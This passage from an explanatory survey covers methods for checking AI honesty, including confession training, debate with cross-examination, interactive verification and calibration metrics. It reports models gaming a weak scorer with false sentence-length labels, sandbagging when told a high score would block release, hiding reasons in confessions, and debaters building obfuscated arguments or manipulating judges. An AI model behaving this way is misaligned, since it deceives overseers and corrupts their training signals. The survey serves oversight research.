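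Read literally, this figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The average alone therefore doesn't show how likely the model is to confess when it misbehaves. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, a figure of 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess in 22% of those.

OpenAI also tested what happens when the scoring model is easy to fool. In one task, the model being trained had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the scorer, which was bad at counting, often accepted them. The same weak scorer judged the confessions, yet these became more accurate during training. By the end, when the model had broken the rules, it admitted this nearly 100% of the time.

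Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by arguing that an honest confession is easier to produce and check than a convincing lie. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer with a cheat, cheating earns more reward on average for the main task. But if a lie in the confession also works 50% of the time, and an admission with evidence convinces the scorer more often, honesty earns more reward on average for the confession.

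This argument is weaker for misconduct that is hard to detect. Suppose the scorer detects an omission 1% of the time but wrongly penalizes an accurate admission 5% of the time. If the two penalties are equal, the model gets a higher average score by leaving the misconduct out. Admitting it scores higher only if the penalty for a detected omission is more than five times the penalty for a misjudged admission. A scorer that has missed a serious fault could also rate a confession as complete when it mentions only a few trivial ones.

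Barak and colleagues reported mixed results from a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to identify this as a failure rather than say it was unsure. But results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The test gave the model a reason to score below 50%, because a higher score would supposedly prevent its release. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit why.

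The researchers also compared confessions with the model's written reasoning as ways to detect particular influences on its behaviour. A monitor often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, but the confession sometimes helped. Many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, and being influenced by a hint isn't necessarily misconduct. Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

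Confessions are better suited to exposing dishonesty than sincere factual mistakes. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions occurred when the model was confused by its instructions or had not realised it had made a mistake. A model that believes a common misconception would not know it had anything to confess. OpenAI also says confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, so a user would still receive the false answer.

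According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also became more willing to admit hidden goals. But the paper warns that training the same weights both to do tasks and to confess could make the model worse at its tasks. Its own method avoids this by putting the honest behaviour in an add-on that is switched off while the model does its main work.

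Asking a model for a self-report may not be enough. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) examined a record that a model wrote alongside its answer, without special training, and found that the record mirrored the answer. Writing both together may make it easier for the model to repeat an omission, but the lack of an honesty reward could also explain why this result differs from OpenAI's.

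Models can also confess to things that aren't true. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers trained models on the outputs of other models with hidden goals, then questioned them about those goals. Confession rates varied greatly with the wording of the question. A comparison model trained on the outputs of a harmless model also confessed to specific harmful goals that nobody had given it. The question largely determined what it confessed to.

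## Cross-examination between debating models before a weaker judge

People who question a model may not know the subject well enough to ask the right questions. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for questions that supervisors can't answer themselves. In a debate, a second copy of the model, with the same knowledge as the first, questions it and argues for the opposing answer. In training, the copy that convinces the judge earns the reward.

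The proposal relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. An argument for a false answer must go wrong somewhere, and if the opponent shows where, the judge only has to check one small step. Suppose a debater defends the wrong result of a 1,000-step calculation. Its opponent can ask for the intermediate result at step 500 and dispute whichever half contains the error. After about ten such rounds, the debaters disagree about a single step.

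Irving and colleagues proved a version of this for ideal debaters with unlimited computing power. They modelled the judge as a program whose number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Debate can lead such a judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. The hardest of these probably take far more steps than the judge could take alone.

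### Words that change their meaning

Ordinary language is less precise than a calculation, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. It might claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and support this with two subclaims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debate can continue with only one of these. If the honest debater disputes the first, the dishonest one lists 2, 3 and 5, and if it disputes the second, the dishonest one lists 5 and 7. Each list looks right, but together they count 5 twice.

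A dishonest debater can change what a term means between steps of an argument. An honest debater could explain a simple case of this trick in a sentence, but it is harder to expose when the judge doesn't know the subject and the debaters have little space. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, for example, "the iceberg" can include the air in one step and leave it out in the next.

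In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a rule against this tactic. The rule came out of tests with human debaters and judges on physics problems. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, which the opponent can later question and quote to the judge. Because the copy was saved before the debate moved on to a particular subclaim, it can't adjust its answers to fit that subclaim.

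In the example, the honest debater asks the copy which of the two ranges includes 5:

- If both do, the subclaims are true but don't add up to five primes, and the honest debater attacks that step.
- If only the first does, the second range contains one prime (7), so the second subclaim is false.
- If only the second does, the first range contains two primes (2 and 3), so the first subclaim is false.

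If several copies of a debater give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The consistency-checking examiner in the previous section depends on finding such a contradiction, but cross-examination in a debate can also defeat a consistent liar. Once the liar's answers fix the meaning of a claim, a knowledgeable opponent can see which part of the argument to attack.

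With this rule, ideal debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on a larger class of problems, NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. Nobody could write out such a proof for the judge, but the copies have to answer questions about any detail of it as if the debater had written it all down beforehand.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and Christiano suggest two substitutes for use in human debates. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can go back to where the disputed term first came up and argue differently from there. In the second, each debater has a teammate who sees the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answers questions about it.

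### Errors that neither debater can find

Cross-examination doesn't help an honest debater who can't tell where the error in the opponent's argument is. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step fails.

One of their examples concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring contest. The honest debater can prove that the number has smaller factors with a test that doesn't find them. The dishonest debater says that it has none, splits the range of possible factors into two parts, and claims that neither part contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one part does. But if it could reliably say which, it could repeat the process to factor the number, which is beyond its ability. If only one part contains a factor each time and the honest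 debater has to guess, its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

Questioning copies of the dishonest debater does not help here, because its claims are clear and it always gives the same answers. When the honest debater says that the dishonest argument must contain an error somewhere, the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof. The judge sees two long arguments in which almost every step that anyone checks is correct.

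Such arguments are easy to construct. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can then defend each assertion by the same method. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, one of which is false.

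Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for factors. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. These looked no different from honest arguments, which were also long and could fail from a single wrong step.

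They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could prove by writing out the whole argument for the judge to check. In the formal theory, this shrinks the class of problems that debate can decide from NEXP to the much smaller MA. Experts often have good reason to be confident in an answer even when they can't set out every step in terms a layperson can verify. A model may also have learned many things from patterns in data that it can't set out in this way, and debate may not be able to draw them out.

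### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the error

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. The prover divides its argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a subclaim, say whether its probability is too high or too low, and defend that view in the next round. The rounds continue until the judge can check the subclaim directly.

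The estimator no longer has to find the false assertion. If it can determine that one of 1,024 assertions is false but not which one, it can give each a probability slightly below 1. The prover can win only by showing that one of these estimates is wrong, and the prover can't locate the error either.

The protocol protects an honest prover only under the stability assumption that the prover has an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Suppose a true conclusion needs 100 independent subclaims, each 99.9% likely. The probability that all of them hold is about 90%. If the estimator rates each subclaim at 99% instead, that probability falls to 37%, although each estimate is off by less than one percentage point. The prover then has little to gain by disputing any of them. A conclusion that rests on several separate lines of evidence is safer, but the proof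 doesn't establish how many questions in medicine, law or history have arguments like that.

### Experiments in which the judge can't see the text

Early experiments restricted what the judge could read, which gave the debaters an advantage. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues used QuALITY, the reading test from the misleading-RLHF experiments described earlier. People with limited access to a passage chose between two answers, with or without short arguments for each. They were no more accurate with one or two rounds of arguments than with none.

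Julian Michael and colleagues had more success on the same test in 2023 with longer debates. The debaters were people who could read the whole story, while the judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted. For comparison, the researchers introduced consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

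Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had neither the story nor the arguments. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. By contrast, in the political conversations discussed earlier, where no opponent challenged the models' claims, more persuasive models were often less accurate.

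Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that letting judges ask questions between rounds made no significant difference, either in their own preliminary tests or in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Apparently the exchange between the debaters helped instead. They also note that debate has less of an advantage when the judge can read the passage, so it may have helped in these results mainly by showing the judge hidden evidence.

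Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested model judges in 2024 on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or the same model.

### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

In the standard version of consultancy, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant is therefore right 50% of the time, however much the consultant knows. Outside the laboratory, an assistant normally chooses its own answer. If it is right 90% of the time, so is a user who always believes it. The ten-point advantage that Michael and colleagues found for debate therefore doesn't mean users would do better with two arguing assistants than with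 one good one.

The handicap lets developers see what happens when a model argues for something false. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that many of the judges' errors in human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A debate always includes a debater with an incentive to reveal that evidence. Standard consultancy is therefore a reasonable test of how well judges resist a deceptive adviser, but a poor estimate of how well they would do with an ordinary one.

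In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger described in 2024, the model argues for whichever answer it considers right. Elasky and colleagues used this fairer version as their baseline.

### Debate as a way of labelling answers

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning need to know which of its answers to reward. Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weaker model decide this. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. In the debates, a critic based on the same model said whether it agreed and why. The weaker model, acting as judge, could see the problem and the solution, and had to label the solution correct or incorrect.

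The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The table shows how much debate changed this score compared with open consultancy, and how often, when the judge gave the right verdict, it had checked the solution itself instead of just summarising what it had read.

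| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

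Debate significantly helped the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. With a simpler prompt, the first pair improved by only 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure. In the three pairs that improved, the judge accepted a smaller share of incorrect solutions, with drops of 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. These errors matter most for training because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning.

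According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of accepting them on trust. Neither condition held in the two pairs that didn't improve. With only five pairs, the experiment can't establish that these conditions explain the difference, or separate their effects.

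In the pairs that improved, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A single independent critique was therefore enough, and it took less computation than further rounds of argument. On these tasks the critic could often point to something the judge could test, such as an input on which the program fails. A judge without access to sources may have no comparable way to test a false claim in a biography.

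### Letting the models agree

Debaters who must defend fixed positions can't concede, even if one notices that it is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead instructs the models to look for the truth together. In each of up to five turns, a model identifies the main point of disagreement, considers the other's evidence, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. The judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

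The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both much weaker. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the column "two separate arguments", each model wrote its arguments without seeing the other's, and the judge read both. The last column shows how often the better of the two strong models was right at the start.

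| Strong models | Judge alone | Two separate arguments | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Average | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but debate was a weak baseline, since judges also did better reading two separate arguments than following a debate. With the first pair of models, separate arguments beat disagreement resolution too. A judge who always followed the better model would have been right more often on average than with any of the three methods, though a judge may not know in advance which model is better.

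The judge also contributes little under this method. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in all but two of 607 cases, so it almost never rejected a wrong answer that both models supported. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason in good faith, and acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat the method, as it could defeat debate.

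Whether disagreement resolution works better than debate may depend on the strength of the judge. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges by how well they answered alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones. The researchers suggest that a stronger judge can learn from the conflict between two arguments, while a weak judge does better when the models resolve their disagreement themselves.

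### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people and models as judges of the same debates. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate.

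The five human experiments had 507 participants, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The debate group started well below chance and so had more room to improve, which makes its final lead of about nine points over the consultancy group a better guide to the advantage of debate than its 16-point gain.

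The next table compares these people with six of the model judges. The models had no instructions about what to believe. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6%* |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
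| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5%* |

Most of these models already gave the right answers before the debate, so it could do little to improve their accuracy. Even after the debate, people were right far less often than the five larger models had been before it, partly because the researchers had recruited so many people with mistaken beliefs. The results support using debate to help people on unfamiliar subjects, but they don't show that people are better judges than models.

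Carro and colleagues also instructed the models to hold a correct or a mistaken belief about each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but had no significant effect on the other three commercial models. The title's claim that weaker models do not correct their judgements is therefore too broad. The instructions told each model to keep its assigned belief unless the arguments against it were strong enough, which may be why some models did not revise theirs.

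Combining several people's verdicts worked better than relying on one. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Groups of models did not gain significantly from debate under any of the voting rules.

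### When one person can verify an answer

Most people who doubt an answer have one assistant to question and no opposing model. Zhang and colleagues worked out when such questioning justifies accepting a claim. They borrow from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. Passing a check counts as evidence only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing it, however the model answers. A request for clarification may help the person choose what to check next, but the reply isn't evidence by itself.

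The main example is a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that sessions with the same speaker don't overlap, then checks one at random against the original records. If the schedule breaks at least one of 20 requirements, each check has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing the problem, whatever the model says.

The calculation also allows for human error. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

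q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person starts with a score of 1, divides it by q̄ after each passed check, and rejects the claim if any check fails. If the person accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ. For example, a threshold of 20 keeps that chance to at most 5%.

With the schedule, q is 0.95, so even an organiser who makes no mistakes would need 59 passed checks. Checking all 20 requirements once would take a third of the work and leave no doubt. Random checks save effort only when each has a good chance of catching a false claim. One such check tests whether a table of numbers is the product of two others. It catches a wrong result at least half the time, so five passes are enough if the person checking makes no mistakes.

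Human errors also cause people to reject true claims. If the person does each of these checks correctly only 90% of the time, q̄ rises to 0.55 and a claim must pass six checks to be accepted. The guaranteed chance that the person accepts a true claim is then only 53% (0.9^6), even if the model always answers well. At 99% reliability, five passes are enough and the guaranteed chance rises to 95%. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue for small checks that people can do reliably, provided that splitting the work makes each check sufficiently easier.

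These guarantees don't cover how most users question a model. If a user asks an assistant where a scientist studied, and then whether it is sure, the chance of exposing a false biography is unknown, since the model may repeat its error. The chance of finding an error can be calculated if the user instead looks up randomly chosen claims in a reliable source. If at least 10% of the claims in a long answer are false, the chance that 29 random lookups find no error is under 5%. But the dialogue then adds little, because the user is relying on the source to find errors.

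Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on two sets of very hard questions, with a second model taking the person's place. Answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations can't show how reliably people carry out such checks.

### Training models through debate

Most of these experiments measured whether a judge reached the right verdict. Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues trained any models on the verdicts. More accurate verdicts should improve training because they reward fewer false answers, but a model in training can learn to exploit the remaining errors.

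A few researchers have trained models to debate. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to debate itself on a reading task. Model judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement. Carro and colleagues mention two further results from 2026. In one, debate training with a weaker judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to manipulate the judge. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task properly) after debate training than after ordinary training on another model's ratings. These results are encouraging, but mathematical accuracy and reward hacking don't measure how many false claims a model makes in long everyday answers.

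A model can also win debates without being truthful. When researchers assign the positions, a model spends half its training defending wrong answers, and it may get better at defending them even if it usually loses. A developer who wants truthful answers outside the debate has to reward those answers directly. The format Elasky and colleagues used would allow this, because the judge rules on a solution the model chose itself.

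Marie Buhl and colleagues set out in 2025 how a developer might argue that debate training had produced an honest system. Elasky and colleagues point out that this argument requires a trustworthy reward as well as assumptions about whether training settles on the best strategy, whether the model tries enough different behaviour during training, and whether dishonest debaters can still win with obfuscated arguments.

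## How stated confidence is measured

Questioning and debate require work from the reader or a second model. If an assistant reported how likely each of its claims was to be true, readers would know which claims to check, saving some of that work. Researchers have several methods for getting a confidence figure from a model and for scoring it, and the choice of methods can change which model looks best.

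### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the words of its answer. They can also ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree, as with semantic entropy. Or they can have the model write a number, such as "70%", next to its answer.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the word probabilities of large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. When the options have letters, the probability of writing "B" is the probability of choosing that option, so differences in wording can't interfere. For open questions, the researchers showed a model its own proposed answer and measured the probability that it would call the answer true. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues tested chat models trained with RLHF and found that the confidence levels the models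 wrote as numbers were usually better calibrated than their word probabilities.

One possible reason is that RLHF changes word probabilities for reasons unrelated to truth. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, matching each answer's chance of being right. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.2 points higher and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that answer by e^2, or about 7.4. The model then gives it 92% of the time, although it has learned nothing about the question. Repeated answers also agree more often, because the model samples them from the same shifted probabilities.

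Measures based on repeated answers have another drawback. As Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, point out, they are good at ranking answers by reliability but are not probabilities. An entropy of 0.61 doesn't tell a reader how likely an answer is to be wrong. A method called Platt scaling converts such a score s into a probability:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(As + B)))

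Researchers choose A and B to fit a set of questions with known answers. The conversion preserves the ranking, so it can't improve a poor one, and it may fail on other kinds of question.

A written number takes little extra computation, and users can read it. But the model generates it like any other text, and may write "95%" whether or not it is likely to be right. Jenane and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, how uncertain it was about its answers to factual questions. The figures it gave barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

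### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

To score stated confidence, researchers need a set of answers they know to be right or wrong. In the formulas below, p is the confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. Researchers sort the N answers into groups with similar confidence, such as 60% to 70%, and calculate

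ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and confidence_g is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. The measure is a proper scoring rule, so a model with a 70% chance of being right gets its best expected score by stating 70%.

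AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures whether right answers come with higher confidence than wrong ones. It is the same measure as the AUC of the lie detectors described earlier. For a right and a wrong answer picked at random,

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong)

Again, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Three imaginary models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Model C gives the same answers as B but assigns 80% wherever B assigns 30%.

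| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 60% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Model C | 60% | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.81 |

Models A and B have no calibration error because each confidence level they state matches how often they are right at that level. In A's Brier score, each of the 60 right answers contributes 0.4² = 0.16 and each of the 40 wrong ones contributes 0.6² = 0.36, for an average of 0.24. B's answers average 0.09 at 90% confidence and 0.21 at 30%, so its overall score is 0.15.

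Model B's AUROC is computed over 2,400 pairs, each made up of one of its 60 right answers and one of its 40 wrong answers. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, and the two are equal in 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750. Counting ties as half gives 1,950 out of 2,400, or 0.81. For Model A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Readers can't work out which answers to trust from calibration alone. Model A can be calibrated just by giving its overall success rate as its confidence in every answer. Someone who accepts only answers with a confidence above 50% would accept all of A's answers, 40 of which are wrong, but only 50 of B's, five of which are wrong.

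Answers that Model C marks "80%" are right only 30% of the time, and its Brier score is worse than Model A's. But someone who knows this record can read its "80%" as 30% and get the same information as from Model B. Model A can't be corrected in this way, because it gives every answer the same number.

The Brier score reflects both kinds of fault. If each group contains the answers with one stated confidence, and a is the overall accuracy,

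Brier score = a(1 − a) − average of (accuracy_g − a)² + average of (confidence_g − accuracy_g)²

where the averages weight each group by its size. For Model C this gives 0.24 − 0.09 + 0.125 = 0.275. The first term is the score of a model that states its overall accuracy every time, as Model A does. It depends on how hard the questions are for the model, so Brier scores from different tests aren't directly comparable.

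The first term also gives a baseline for judging real results. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state its confidence. Its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while its accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, the model would have had a much better Brier score, 0.226, if it had stated 34.5% confidence in every answer. After training, stating 35.8% every time would have scored 0.230. The trained model's score was better than that, so it had learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, as well as to state lower confidence overall.

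ECE depends on how researchers group the answers. Suppose one group covers stated confidences from 50% to 100%. Half its answers have a stated confidence of 60% and half 100%, and 80% of each half are right. The group's average confidence matches its accuracy, so the ECE is 0, although every stated confidence is off by 20 points. Narrow groups avoid this but may contain too few answers to measure accuracy reliably. If a well-calibrated model gives ten answers at 70% confidence, the share that are right will differ from 70% by 11 points on average through chance.

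Calibration and AUROC can also favour different training methods. Jenane and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual questions, rewarding one for a good Brier score and the other for matching a value derived from how much repeated answers varied. They tested both on new factual questions and on school mathematics, which neither had seen in training. In all three rows of the table, the model reasoned about its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure.

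| | Facts: ECE | Facts: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Repeated-answer reward | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

The Brier reward worsened calibration on mathematics but made the confidence figures better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two training methods look about equally good by AUROC alone, but the second is far better by ECE. The experiment used one small model, so it doesn't show which method works better in general.

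### Calibration on questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, made calibration error a familiar figure in comparisons of leading models. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the test in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Models state a confidence with each answer, and the test reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. Model C would score 0.35 on this measure instead of 0.25.

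A refusal counts as a wrong answer for accuracy. Its effect on the calibration error depends on the confidence stated with it, so a model that declined to answer and wrote "0%" would be perfectly calibrated on that question.

Calibration error on such a test depends heavily on accuracy. A model that always writes "90%" and gets 10% of the questions right has an error of 80 points. If a later version still always writes "90%" but gets 60% right, the error falls to 30 points, even though the later version is no better at recognising its mistakes. A drop in calibration error on a test that models used to fail is therefore weak evidence of better self-knowledge unless AUROC or a similar measure also improves.

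### Tests that let a model decline

Assistants usually don't give their confidence as a number. They either answer or say that they don't know, and the test's designers have to decide how heavily to penalize a refusal.

For SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions described earlier, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, chose questions with a single indisputable answer and collected them adversarially against GPT-4's responses. The usual summary score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For c correct answers, i incorrect ones and a refusals, it simplifies to

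F = 2c / (2c + 2i + a)

A refusal therefore adds half as much to the denominator as a wrong answer. Replacing a refusal with a guess that has probability q of being right adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so guessing raises the score whenever q is greater than F/2.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced the test to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates and incorrect reference answers and balancing the topics. It kept the F score, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro led at the time with 55.6. A model with that F score could still raise its score by guessing when it had only a 28% chance of being right.

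AA-Omniscience penalises guessing more. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built it for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. With p now standing for the number of partially correct answers, the two main measures besides accuracy are

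net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

In the net score, a refusal counts 0 and a wrong answer −1, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing every question would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested. None of those models attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

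The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by the number of questions it fails to get right, which includes those it answers partially or refuses. It is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are false. A model with 90 right answers, nine wrong ones and one refusal has a hallucination rate of 90%. A model with ten right answers, 45 wrong ones and 45 refusals has a rate of 50%, although it makes five times as many errors. A model that refuses every question has a rate of 0%, the best possible score.

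In the first results, from 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Their hallucination rates of 64% and 81% imply that they gave wrong answers to about 39% and 49% of all questions, respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus had a lower accuracy, 36%, but it gave wrong answers to fewer questions, about 31%, and had the best net score, 4.8.

The first section compares the SimpleQA results of two OpenAI models, of which only gpt-5-thinking-mini often declined to answer. These results show how much the treatment of refusals matters.

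| Measure | Treatment of a refusal | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Same as a wrong answer | 24 | 22 |
| F score | Half the weight of a wrong answer | 24 | 30 |
| Net score | 0, compared with −1 for a wrong answer | −51 | −4 |

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain only questions that have an answer, so a perfect model would never decline. AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, includes questions that nobody can answer as asked, for example because they omit necessary information or rest on a false premise, and counts declining them as correct. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, because knowing the limits of its memory is a different skill from noticing a fault in a question.

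### The strongest models in late 2026

Artificial Analysis released a new version of its test in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Some are public, which could help models trained on them, but scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

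In early November, a different model led each of the three measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. Shares marked with an asterisk in the table are calculated from the published scores using the formulas above, and may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

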